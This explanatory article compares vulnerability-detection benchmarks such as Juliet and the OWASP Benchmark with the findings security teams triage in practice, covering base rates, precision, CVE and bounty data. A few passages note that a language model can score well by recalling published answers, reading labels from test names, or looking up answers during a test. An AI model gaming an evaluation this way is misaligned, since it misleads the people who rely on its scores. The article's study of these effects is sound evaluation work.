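# How benchmarks for AI vulnerability detection differ from the findings security teams see

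## Findings, benchmarks and scores

AI vulnerability detection is the use of machine learning, and increasingly of large language models, to search software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Researchers and companies compare these systems on benchmarks, which are collections of code with known answers. Security teams, and the often unpaid maintainers of open-source software, receive reports from these systems about their own code. They have no answer key, so they must work out which reports are true. The simulation-reality gap is the difference between a tool's benchmark score and its usefulness on the code and findings that these practitioners handle.

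### From a tool's report to a public record

Larkspur, a hypothetical open-source library, makes thumbnails from image files. One of its functions reads a picture's width from the file and copies a row of pixels into a block of memory without checking that the row fits. If the width is too large, the copy runs past the end of the block and overwrites the memory after it.

Static analysers, also called SAST (static application security testing) tools, use rules to search source code for flaws without running it. When an analyser flags a line, it reports the file, the line and the suspected kind of flaw. Such a report, whether from a tool or a person, is called a finding, and it may be wrong. As Ristea, McFadden and colleagues (2026) explain in *Direction for Detection*, their survey of 87 influential works on machine-learning detectors, no static method can decide for every possible program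 whether it is free of vulnerabilities, so practical tools approximate and some error is unavoidable. For example, an analyser might flag two lines that copy data without checking its length. If the function that calls the second copy has already checked the length, the second finding is false.

An out-of-bounds write is numbered CWE-787 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of weakness. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that, in some circumstances, "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". According to the glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a CWE number stands for a type of flaw, while a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number stands for one publicly known flaw in a specific product.

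Larkspur's flaw has no CVE yet. It must first go through triage, the review that decides whether a finding is real, new and worth fixing. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The missing width check would not qualify if the width could only ever come from a trusted settings file, because an attacker would gain nothing from it. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* lists four verdicts maintainers can reach on a report: intended behavior, an ordinary bug, a feature request or a vulnerability. The security issue stays open only if they decide it is a vulnerability.

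A proof of concept, an input or script that shows a vulnerability can be triggered, makes that decision much easier. In this case it is a malformed image that crashes Larkspur. GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022) advises people who report flaws to include either reproducible steps or a working proof of concept, partly because the developers who handle reports often have no security background. Ristea and colleagues say that producing a proof of concept takes significantly more resources than detection, though it weeds out false positives and provides a test for the repair.

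Larkspur's maintainers confirm the flaw, agree with the reporter on how long to keep it private, and write a two-line repair that compares the width with the size of the block. The recorded code change is called the fix commit. They then ask a CVE Numbering Authority, one of the organisations that can issue these identifiers, for a number. This example uses CVE-1900-0042 because the CVE Program reserves the prefix "CVE-1900-" for examples. On release day the maintainers publish the repaired version and an announcement, and users learn that they should update.

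The resulting public list includes only some of what people find. Numbering authorities should not issue CVEs for products that were never publicly available, and must not issue them for flaws built deliberately for teaching or research. If Larkspur's code had been in a company's internal tool, the finding would have been just as true but would normally have received no CVE. The number of CVEs can also differ from the number of findings. If one overflow happens only when another happens first, the CVE Program treats the two as a single vulnerability, but a tool that flags both lines produces two findings. When several products share the same vulnerable code, they share one CVE, however many teams have to triage it.

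### What a benchmark contains

A benchmark consists of a set of examples, a right answer for each, and a rule that turns a tool's answers into a score. Vulnerability detection benchmarks get their examples in five main ways. A template suite is a set of small test programs generated from patterns, each with a known flaw or known to have none. Planted bugs are flaws that a tool, a person or a language model deliberately adds to an existing program. A mined dataset takes its examples automatically from fix commits in public repositories, so Larkspur's two-line repair could end up in one. A vulnerable-patched pair contains the same piece of code before and after its fix. Whole-program benchmarks give the tool a complete project and often run the software to check whether a reported flaw exists.

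A benchmark counts a report as a mistake if it matches nothing in the answer key, but the key may be incomplete. For this reason, *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026), which compares scanners that look for already published flaws in software components, calls such reports "ground-truth-relative false positives." Some of them may concern real vulnerabilities that had not yet been added to the reference database when the researchers copied it.

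Benchmarks also differ in how much code the tool is given and how much detail it must report. In a function-level test, the model is given a single function and must classify it as vulnerable or not. This is the usual test in the field. In the survey by Ristea and colleagues, 55 of the 87 works take a function as input and label the whole function, and 75 ask only for a yes or no. The imaginary analyser's report on Larkspur included more detail, giving a line and a vulnerability type. Most detection tools used in industry also report the type, because whoever does the triage needs it.

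### Scores and the base rate

Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that a tool reports, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it wrongly reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real vulnerabilities. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The base rate is the share of examined code that is vulnerable. The following example applies a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate to two sets of 10,000 functions that differ only in their base rate.

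| | Half the functions vulnerable | One function in 100 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmless functions | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Right reports | 4,500 | 90 |
| Wrong reports | 250 | 495 |
| Missed vulnerabilities | 500 | 10 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.95% |

With the same detector, almost every report is right on the balanced set, but more than five in six are wrong on the set where flaws are rare. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is small, there are so many harmless functions that even a small f produces more wrong reports than there are real flaws. At a base rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.9% for half the reports to be right.

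(Practitioners sometimes say "false positive rate" when they mean the share of reports that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. In the right-hand column the two quantities are 5% and 84.6%, so it pays to check which one a tool's vendor has in mind.)

Nobody has a firm figure for the base rate in ordinary software, and it surely varies between projects. In *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) mention one vulnerable function in every 500 written in C by experienced developers, but as an illustration and without a source. At that rate, the detector above would make 18 correct reports and 499 false ones. The rate also differs greatly between datasets, even for the same project. In two of the collections that Guo and colleagues used, vulnerable functions make up 51% and 3.7% of the examples from the video software FFmpeg.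 The same detector would have a precision of about 95% on the first set of FFmpeg examples and 41% on the second.

Accuracy, the share of all examples that a tool classifies correctly, hides the problem. In the table, it rises as the reports get worse, and a detector that never reports anything would beat this one on the right-hand set, with 99%. F1 does reflect the decline, but only if the test set has a realistic base rate. *AEGIS* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a balanced test set of 435 vulnerable and 435 patched functions. On that set, a program that calls every function vulnerable has perfect recall, a precision of one half, an F1 of 0.67 and a false positive rate of 100%. On the set with one vulnerable function in 100, the same program would have an F1 of 0.02.

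Researchers also disagree about which errors F1 penalises too lightly. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that it is too lenient on false alarms because nearly all code is harmless, so a tool with a high F1 may still be useless. They prefer to cap the false positive rate at a low level, such as 0.5%, and then measure how many vulnerabilities the tool misses. *RealVuln* (2026) argues that misses should be penalised more heavily than false alarms, because an attacker needs only one missed flaw. It favours F3, a variant of F1 that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. In its example, a tool with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate protects more code than one with 25% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

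On the 10,000 functions of which 100 are vulnerable, the first tool would find 90 flaws and add 2,970 wrong reports, while the second would find 25 and add 495. A team using the first tool would therefore read about 39 more reports for each of the 65 extra flaws. A bank preparing for an audit might accept that extra work, but it would be too much for two volunteers who look after Larkspur in the evenings. *RealVuln* concedes that equal weights may suit scanning during development, where noisy alerts erode trust. Since the right balance depends on who reads the reports, the recommendation of Ristea and colleagues to publish recall at a range of false positive rates seems the sounder one, because each team can then look up the recall at a rate it can handle.

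### Three questions behind one number

Even a well-chosen metric on a realistic test set can leave it unclear what a tool is good at. A single score runs together three questions:

- Can the tool recognise a flaw it is shown?
- Can it find one in a large program?
- Is what it reports worth a person's time?

A function-level test measures whether a model can recognize a vulnerability. Someone extracts Larkspur's row-copying function from the library and asks the model whether the function is vulnerable, so the model doesn't have to search the library for it.

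To find the flaw, a tool has to start with the whole library and no hint, choose where to look, and follow the width from the code that reads the file to the code that copies the row. A model that recognises the flaw when shown the function alone may never reach it in the full library. But seeing the whole program can also help, because the model can check whether the calling function checks the length, which it can't do from one function.

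Recall and precision depend only on whether findings are true, but a true finding may still not be worth someone's time. It may concern a test script that nobody ships, repeat a report from last month, or come with so little explanation that confirming it takes two days. Security teams need to know whether a finding is real, new and worth fixing, and the usual metrics cover only the first of these. F1 is nevertheless the field's most common measure, and 68 of the 87 works that Ristea and colleagues surveyed report it. Because so many of those works use function-level tests, the typical published score mainly measures recognition of vulnerable functions, at whatever base rate the dataset's builders chose.

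Contamination, the presence of benchmark examples or their answers in a model's training data, can make even that answer unreliable. Larkspur's fix commit, CVE record and maintainers' announcement are all public. A language model trained on them may recall that the old function is vulnerable without analyzing the code, and its score would be the same either way. Ding and colleagues examine a related problem with detectors that researchers train themselves, which is that copies of one function can appear in both the training and test parts of the same dataset. A tool that works as an agent, with access to files or the internet, could look up the published answer during the test even if it had not trained on it.

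Keeping a test set secret removes the most direct way for its contents to enter a model's training data. Ristea and colleagues recommend a secret test set with a public leaderboard, but they warn against relying on dates, because a benchmark released after a model's stated training cutoff may still contain code that the model was trained on.

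## What security teams find and triage in practice

Organisations that test software, catalogue vulnerabilities or pay for reports keep records of what people find, independently of AI benchmarks. Their records rank different flaws first, mostly because one organisation counts applications, another counts CVEs and a third counts reports that earned a bounty.

### Applications, CVEs and bounties

OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security, ranks the ten most serious risks to web applications every few years. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications, with data from security companies such as Veracode, Sonar, Semgrep and Bugcrowd, and from several anonymous donors. Broken access control, which lets users see or do things that the application should forbid, ranks first. On average, 3.73% of the applications had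 at least one of the 40 weaknesses in that category. Security misconfiguration is second, at 3.00%. Injection, where a program treats an attacker's text as a command, is fifth, although it has more CVEs than any other category.

OWASP's ranking considers how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage they can do, as well as the percentage of applications affected. Cryptographic failures therefore come fourth even though they affect only 3.80% of applications. OWASP ignores how often a flaw recurs within one application, so four instances count the same as 4,000. This is reasonable because manual testers tend to list a repeated flaw once, while automated tools list every instance. But whoever triages the automated tool's output still has to deal with each instance.

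OWASP warns that the data behind its Top 10 mostly cover what the industry can test for automatically. It therefore chooses two of the ten categories from a survey of practitioners. Business logic flaws, such as a clerk being able to approve her own refund, are hard to test for automatically, so the data probably undercount them.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) uses CVEs instead. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser, ranks first. SQL injection, an attack on database queries, is second, and cross-site request forgery, which makes a browser send a request its user didn't intend, is third. Missing authorization is fourth, and the out-of-bounds write, Larkspur's kind of flaw, is fifth. Seven of the 25 entries are memory errors, and five concern permissions or login.

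According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the ranking covers 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. For each weakness, MITRE takes the number of records and their average severity, rescales both to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

score = frequency × severity × 100

The frequencies in the formula rely on categories that are sometimes uncertain. MITRE's automated checks flagged 9,468 records, 24% of the total, because their category looked too vague or possibly wrong. The organisations that had published the records confirmed or corrected 2,459 of these, and MITRE's staff reviewed only some of the rest.

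A change in counting also moved several ranks. Earlier editions folded specific weaknesses into a simplified set of 130, while the 2025 edition counts them separately. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives the example of CWE-269, improper privilege management, which dropped off the list with 219 records but would have had 633 if MITRE had included all its subtypes. Three kinds of buffer overflow entered the list because they were no longer folded into a broader category. A change of rank between 2024 and 2025 is therefore poor evidence that programmers make a mistake more or less often.

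The weaknesses attackers exploit also differ from the list's ranking. Cross-site scripting tops the list but accounts for only 7 entries in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, while operating-system command injection, in ninth place, accounts for 20. Both counts are small because MITRE found only 182 records in that catalogue for the whole period.

Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payments between July 2025 and June 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). The previous year's totals were about 84,900 reports and $81 million, according to HackerOne's *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*.

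Reports of cross-site scripting and SQL injection declined that year, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. Reports of prompt injection, where text from an attacker overrides a language model's instructions, rose by 540%. Cross-site scripting is the largest category overall in an older HackerOne breakdown, but it is split into subtypes there, so improper access control is listed first, with 13% of all valid reports.

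MITRE, meanwhile, counted over 3,000 more CVEs for cross-site scripting than the year before. The fall in bounty reports and the rise in CVEs can both be accurate, because CVEs cover products that anyone can obtain and the total number of CVEs grew, while bounties reflect what a fairly small group of organisations will pay for. SC Media reports that the 100 largest programmes paid $51 million of the $81 million.

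Suppose a company's private web shop doesn't check who is requesting an invoice. That flaw could appear in OWASP's data and could earn a bounty, but it would normally get no CVE. Larkspur's overflow would get a CVE, but the project's two volunteers have no money for bounties, and OWASP would count the flaw only if a data donor found it while testing a web application.

All of these sources omit undiscovered flaws and many discovered ones. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes research on "silent" fixes, in which developers repair a security flaw without requesting a CVE or, often, publishing any advisory. A substantial fraction of real repairs happens this way. The public lists are best read as a record of what testers look for and what organisations choose to disclose.

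### How many alarms are real

The lists also cover only the findings that remain after triage. Before triage, most of a static analyser's findings are false positives, at least in the settings researchers have studied.

The most detailed recent account is *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which uses review records from September 2024 to June 2025 from the advertising division of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Tencent's own analyser checks each of the division's code changes. A developer reviews every alarm, and a second person checks any that the developer thinks are false. The study covers the three most common kinds of bug and removes duplicates, alarms about deprecated code, and cases without enough context or a clear verdict. Of the 433 alarms that remained, 105 (24%) were real. The share falls below 10% when the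 removed records are counted.

The share of alarms that were real varied widely by kind of bug. It was 41% for out-of-bounds access, 21% for null pointers and 12% for division by zero. An analyser's overall precision therefore depends partly on which kinds of bug the code contains.

Each round of review takes about ten minutes. If a real bug needs one round and a false alarm needs two, the 433 alarms take about 72 minutes of review per real bug. With only one real alarm in ten, that rises to over three hours. These numbers are rough because the ten minutes is an estimate from interviews with five employees. Reviewers also judged whether a bug was real, not whether an attacker could use it. A division by zero might only stop an advertising report from loading, so the share of alarms that reveal a vulnerability can only be lower.

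Tencent accepts this many false alarms because it would rather review them than miss bugs. Du and colleagues also tried filtering the alarms with language models. Their best method removed 94% to 98% of the false ones, depending on the model, but also discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs.

Google made the opposite choice for Tricorder, its system for showing analysers' warnings during code review. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), each analyser must keep its false positive rate below a set limit, which Google measures by how developers respond to the warnings. A true warning can therefore count as a false positive if developers dismiss it. Google's and Tencent's false positive rates aren't comparable because the two companies define the term differently.

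Open-source code produces many more alarms. *VulnSAGE* (2026) ran five static analysers on the 200 most-starred C and C++ repositories on GitHub and kept the 45,440 alarms about five families of memory-handling flaw. An automated judge that uses a language model filtered out 97.7% of them. This figure is consistent with Tencent's experience, but it doesn't measure the analysers' precision, because the judge may have dismissed real flaws and kept false ones. Maintainers confirmed ten previously unknown defects from the remaining alarms.

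A tool can also flag a vulnerable function for an unrelated reason. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation of analysers on C and C++ code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. Many of the warnings inside vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. A test that checks only whether the tool flags a vulnerable function would count these warnings as correct, but a reviewer would have to discard them and might never see the actual flaw.

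Researchers who build static security analysers seldom measure how often their tools are wrong or whether the vulnerabilities they find are exploitable. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 such analysers, found 43 papers that report precision and nine that report a false positive rate. Only one measures whether attackers could exploit the vulnerabilities the tool detects. Papers much more often report a count of detections with no error rate.

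### Why teams close true reports

A report can be accurate and still lead to no repair, often because someone has already reported the same problem. *VulnSAGE* merged alerts that had the same cause, which reduced the 1,040 that passed its automated judge to 486 candidate defects.

Bounty programmes have the same problem with reports from people. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) draws on Google's internal records. Most reports that outsiders send to Google give its product teams nothing to fix, and reviewers mark some of the remaining bugs as duplicates. After this filtering, the company's main and cloud programmes had 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers across 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues chose those years partly to avoid the later surge in reports written with AI tools, so their data show how much filtering was needed before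 that surge.

Other reports concern code that never runs. *CAPE* (2026) examined 6,138 CVEs that a scanner had reported in 30 projects. The scanner compares a project's installed components with lists of published vulnerabilities, which is simpler than finding new ones. In 43.3% of cases, the project's own code could not reach the vulnerable part. The share was 53.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 27.4% for Python ones. JavaScript projects install many build tools that the finished product never calls. In one project, 530 of 696 reported CVEs were unreachable.

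*CAPE* classes these as false positives "in context". That seems reasonable for a team deciding what to fix this week, but the installed component does have the flaw, and a benchmark that checks reports against a list of CVEs would mark every one of them correct. The researchers judged reachability without running the programs, so they may have misclassified some flaws as reachable or unreachable.

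Security teams sometimes accept the risk of leaving a finding unfixed. *Static Security Vulnerability Scanning of Proprietary and Open-Source Software* (2025) reports a scan of one company's online product that produced nearly 5,000 findings, none rated high or critical. The staff discussed whether each type was worth fixing. Some were easy to fix in one central place, and there was no good reason to leave debugging features on in the live product. For other types, leaving the code unchanged was a legitimate outcome. According to earlier work cited in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, developers also suppress warnings because the code belongs to a third party or because the message is too imprecise to act on.

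The number of valid reports still open at HackerOne grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though the average time to resolve one fell from 135 days to 62. The 111 security leaders HackerOne surveyed said it takes 30 hours on average to validate one critical finding. That figure is their own estimate, and HackerOne sells services for clearing such backlogs, but it is plausible that validation takes far longer than Tencent's ten or twenty minutes. Tencent's reviewers were checking a marked line in familiar code, whereas a critical bounty report may require staff to reproduce an attack on a running system. Any estimate of triage time therefore needs to specify what kind of finding it covers.

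### What practitioners think of AI tools

Complaints about false positives are older than AI detectors. Over two-thirds of the papers reviewed in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) mention false positives as a problem for developers who use static analysers, nearly twice as many as mention poor output, the next most common complaint.

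Most users of AI tools like them, but their main complaint is false or overstated findings. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) reports a survey of 60 security practitioners in 27 countries, conducted between March and May 2025. Of the 51 who had used AI tools for vulnerability management, 69% were satisfied and 10% were dissatisfied. In answers to an open question about problems, the researchers counted 31 references to false positives, invented findings or overstated risk, 23 to missing context and 21 to incomplete coverage. One respondent had spent five hours testing a reported CVE that turned out not to matter. However, the answers about strengths included nine references to AI reducing false positives.

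Four in five of the users treat the tools' output as a recommendation that a person must review, and only 6% let AI make decisions with minimal oversight. This may explain why users are satisfied despite their complaints, since a false alarm takes up time but rarely leads to a bad decision. Satisfaction is weaker evidence about missed flaws, because users can't see most of what a tool overlooks. All the respondents came from one freelancing website, and Kholoosi and colleagues note that people in large or heavily regulated organisations may be underrepresented. Some complaints, such as models that could take in only small pieces of code at a time, may have become outdated since spring 2025.

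In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) built a code editor extension and tested it both on a benchmark and in ordinary work, through a user study at Microsoft. The extension used CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to raise alerts and GPT-4 to filter them. On SVEN, a benchmark of vulnerabilities from open-source Python projects, it reached 80% precision and 32% recall. The researchers considered that precision good enough, citing earlier work in which most developers tolerated up to one wrong warning in five.

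Seventeen professional developers then ran the tool on projects they worked on. They scanned 24 projects with 1.7 million lines of code and received 170 alerts. Many were false, often because the tool had analyzed a snippet without the code that made it safe. The developers also disliked having to start each scan by hand, and three-quarters of the suggested repairs were unsuitable to apply without changes. Ten of the 17 would still use the tool again.

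The benchmark may not account for the whole drop, because other things changed too. SVEN is in Python, while most of the developers' projects were in C# or TypeScript. All the participants already had a security tool checking their code, which had probably removed the more obvious flaws and so lowered both the base rate and the precision. The study is also small, and its models are now old. The participants used the tool for 28 minutes on average, and more than half had experience building static analysers, so they may have judged it unusually harshly or leniently.

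Lack of context also comes up in wider reviews. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), which gathers studies of industrial practice, reports that security teams treat findings from AI detectors as tentative, partly because the detectors can rely on superficial patterns. Practitioners in those studies also say that security tools in general cover protocol logic (the rules about which steps must happen in which order) poorly. These opinions and recollections show where people lose time and trust, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

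### Practice in figures

Research on detectors covers a narrower set of problems than vulnerability records do. Ristea and colleagues report that 87% of the influential works that target a single language focus on C or C++. Memory errors, which are typical of those two languages, make up seven of the 25 entries on MITRE's list, and the top three entries are all web flaws.

Some properties that matter for a comparison have no direct measurement, and the most awkward of these is the base rate, the share of code that is vulnerable. The share of alarms that are real can't stand in for it, because an analyser doesn't flag code at random. OWASP's percentages can't either, because they refer to whole applications, each of which may contain thousands of functions.

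| Property | Measured value in practice |
|---|---|
| Language | No overall share of findings by language. Seven of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's list are memory errors, typical of C and C++. |
| Kind of flaw | Broken access control affects 3.73% of applications tested (OWASP). Cross-site scripting ranks first among CVEs (MITRE). Improper access control made up 13% of valid bounty reports in an older edition (HackerOne). |
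| Number of files involved | No measured value. Developers complained of alerts that ignored relevant code elsewhere (Steenhoek and colleagues). |
| Base rate | No measured value per function. Of the alarms in one company's cleaned dataset, 24% were real bugs, and fewer than 10% were with discarded records included (Du and colleagues). |
| Dependence on configuration | Misconfiguration affects 3.00% of applications tested (OWASP). |
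| Dependence on business rules | No measured value. Five of the 25 weaknesses concern permissions or login, which often depend on such rules (MITRE). |

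## Test suites generated from templates

A template suite consists of small programs written around flaws chosen in advance. The two best-known are Juliet, which covers C, C++, Java and C#, and the OWASP Benchmark, which covers Java web applications. Both are older than today's language models and were designed for comparing conventional security scanners.

### How the NSA generated Juliet

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote Juliet, and the standards institute NIST distributes it. The suite's user guide, NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012), counts 61,387 test cases in those two languages, with 8.7 million lines of code. The agency produced most of them in four steps:

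1. Choose one weakness and one specific form of it. CWE-126, for example, means reading past the end of a buffer (a block of memory), and one form of it does this in a loop that copies characters. The suite has 1,617 such forms in 118 CWE categories.
2. Write the flaw and at least one harmless counterpart. Many flaws have a source, where dangerous data comes from, and a sink, where the program uses it. Making either one safe removes the flaw.
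3. Run a template engine, which wraps the flaw and its counterpart in a series of numbered "flow variants". Variant 01 is the plain version. Variants 02 to 22 add control flow, such as an `if` whose condition is always true. Variants from 31 upwards send the data through other variables, functions or files before the program uses it.
4. Label the result. The flawed function has "bad" in its name, the harmless ones have "good", and the file name includes the CWE number.

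The CWE-126 case looks like this in simplified form:

```c
void bad() {
    char *data = malloc(SMALL);        // bad source
    for (int i = 0; i < LARGE; i++)    // bad sink
        dest[i] = data[i];
}

void goodG2B() {
    char *data = malloc(LARGE);        // good source
    for (int i = 0; i < LARGE; i++)    // same sink
        dest[i] = data[i];
}
```

In the bad function, the block is too small, so the loop reads beyond it. In `goodG2B` ("good to bad"), the same loop is harmless because the block is large enough. Other cases also have a `goodB2G` function, in which the source is bad but the sink handles the data safely. A copy of the suite on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, *juliet test suite c 1 3*, includes this case in flow variant 53, which passes the data through four functions in four separate files without changing the flaw.

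On Juliet, a tool earns credit when it reports the intended weakness in a "bad" function and gets a false positive when it reports that weakness in a "good" one. This makes scoring easy to automate, but a language model can read the answer from the names or from comments that mark the flaw. Before using Juliet, *VulnLLM-R* (2025) deleted all comments and replaced the telltale function names. In the Java cases, it also replaced class names, variable names and printed messages that contained words such as "cwe" or "good". *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also removed the compiler switches OMITBAD and OMITGOOD. Juliet scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers removed the same hints.

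### What the NSA wanted it for

When the NSA used real programs in earlier studies of static analysers, someone had to review every warning and often couldn't determine in a reasonable time whether it was correct. Nobody had a complete list of the flaws, so the NSA couldn't count the ones the tools missed. The agency also considered planting flaws in real programs, but decided that this would be too complex and would test fewer constructs.

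The guide warns that even the more complex cases are simple compared with real code, so tools may find flaws in them that they would rarely find elsewhere. It also warns that the suite tests each type of flaw without regard to how common it is, so two tools with similar scores could perform very differently on real software if one finds common flaws and the other finds rare ones.

Juliet is part of SARD, a larger NIST collection. *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)* (Black, 2025) reports that the collection has over 450,000 programs in five languages. Most are synthetic and a page or two long, and 248,592 come from a single generated suite of PHP tests. SARD also has more than 170 full-sized production programs and 7,770 variations of such programs with planted bugs.

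Black argues that an ideal suite would have realistic code, known bugs, and many varied examples, but that each existing kind of suite has only two of these. Juliet has known bugs and many examples, but its code is "far from what is usually written and used". Black also advises great care in training machine-learning systems on Juliet, because the names in its code reveal the labels and the cases are so alike that their variety may be an illusion.

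### The OWASP Benchmark and its score

Version 1.2 of the OWASP Benchmark, from 2016, has 2,740 test cases, down from 20,983 in the first version. OWASP reduced the number so that tools that attack a running application could run against them all, and it made every case executable. Each case is a servlet, a small Java program that answers web requests, and contains either one real vulnerability or one decoy. OWASP took the coding patterns from real applications, but it says most of the tests are considerably simpler than those applications.

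Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example of a decoy, shortened here:

```java
String param = request.getHeader("BenchmarkTest00171"); // user input
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");                             // fixed text
map.put("keyB", param);
String bar = map.get("keyA");                           // the fixed text
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
```

The code puts the user's text in one entry of the map but builds the command from the other, so an attacker can't influence the command. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used static analysers, still report a command injection because they track that user data went into the map and that something came out, but don't check which entry it came from.

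The benchmark's score is the true positive rate (recall) minus the false positive rate, in percentage points. A tool that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect tool scores 100. In Xiong and Zhang's tests, CodeQL flagged 97.0% of the 1,415 vulnerable cases and 68.2% (904) of the 1,325 harmless ones, so its score is 28.8.

The table adds the other analysers from that study and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on the same cases without further training.

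| System | Recall | False positive rate | Score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% | 28.8 | 0.74 |
| Semgrep | 90.4% | 74.8% | 15.6 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 76.3% | 6.7 | 0.65 |
| SonarQube | 95.6% | 94.6% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Flagging every case | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.68 |

SonarQube and Joern have the same score, although SonarQube flags almost everything and Joern almost nothing. Their F1 scores differ, but F1 also ranks Llama above Qwen, even though Llama marked only eight of the 1,325 harmless cases as safe. Readers learn more from the separate rates for vulnerable and harmless cases than from either score.

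These scores pool all the cases, whereas OWASP's overall score is an average over the 11 categories, as Microsoft points out in describing its own result. In OWASP's score, one of the 35 cases on XPath injection, an attack on queries to XML data, therefore counts for far more than one of the 504 on SQL injection.

The rule for matching alerts to cases can make a bigger difference. Xiong and Zhang count a case as flagged if the tool raises any alert in it, and under that rule CodeQL flags every harmless case in the weak-randomness category. *ZeroFalse* (2025), which also ran CodeQL on the suite, lists no false positives in that category, probably because it counted only alerts about the weakness under test.

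Vendors have also disputed some of the answers. According to SonarSource's *Takeaways from building a SAST product*, a commercial edition of SonarQube scored 84 in 2019, compared with 1.0 in the table. SonarSource used a different edition from the one in the table, looked only at injection cases, and discarded 372 of those 1,572 cases as irrelevant. Some of the discarded cases are marked vulnerable because they merely create a Java file object, but SonarSource sees a risk only when the program reads or writes the file.

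Fluid Attacks' *OWASP Benchmark results* gives the company's scanner a perfect score of 100, and Datadog reports 100% accuracy for a tool that monitors the application while it runs. The benchmark can't rank tools against each other once they reach the maximum score.

### What the templates fix in advance

In both suites the path from source to sink is short. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Juliet's simplest examples average 38.5 lines, and an OWASP case fits in one servlet. A tool rarely has to search for the relevant code, whereas it would have to in a library like Larkspur.

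Xiong and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, alerts from static analysers and asked which were false. When the model saw only the flagged file, it recognised about 77% of the false alarms on the OWASP Benchmark, but only 36% of those from five real C and C++ projects. When it could also open other files and work in several steps, it recognised about 94% and 95.5% respectively. These abilities helped much more on the real projects, though how much more is uncertain, because those projects supplied only 22 false alarms and were in different languages from the benchmark.

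Each Juliet case targets a single flaw. According to the NSA's guide, the suite also contains many unintended, unmarked flaws, so people who use it to study analysers typically ignore reports of any type other than the targeted one. A scanner could therefore raise ten irrelevant warnings per file without lowering its score.

The cases also closely resemble one another. Juliet has 61,387 cases covering 1,617 forms of flaw, or about 38 cases per form. When Chen and colleagues prepared the suite for training, they got about 3,100 examples from the plain variant alone and about 70,700 from the full set, which is built around the same flaws. A count of test cases therefore greatly overstates how many different problems a tool has solved.

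The mix of weaknesses depends on what the engine can generate. Juliet's C and C++ part has 2,680 cases of freeing memory that isn't on the heap (the area for blocks that a program requests as it runs), but only 459 of using memory after freeing it. It covers 11 of the 25 weaknesses on the 2011 Top 25 list. Ten of the 14 missing weaknesses are design problems that don't fit the template, including cross-site request forgery and missing authorization, which ranked third and fourth on MITRE's 2025 edition of the list. Weak random numbers make up 18% of the OWASP Benchmark's cases, and it has no category for missing authorization.

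The share of vulnerable cases in these suites is far higher than any plausible share in ordinary software. In the OWASP Benchmark, 51.6% of cases are vulnerable, and CodeQL's precision is 60%. If one case in 100 were vulnerable and CodeQL's true positive and false positive rates stayed the same, its precision would be 1.4%.

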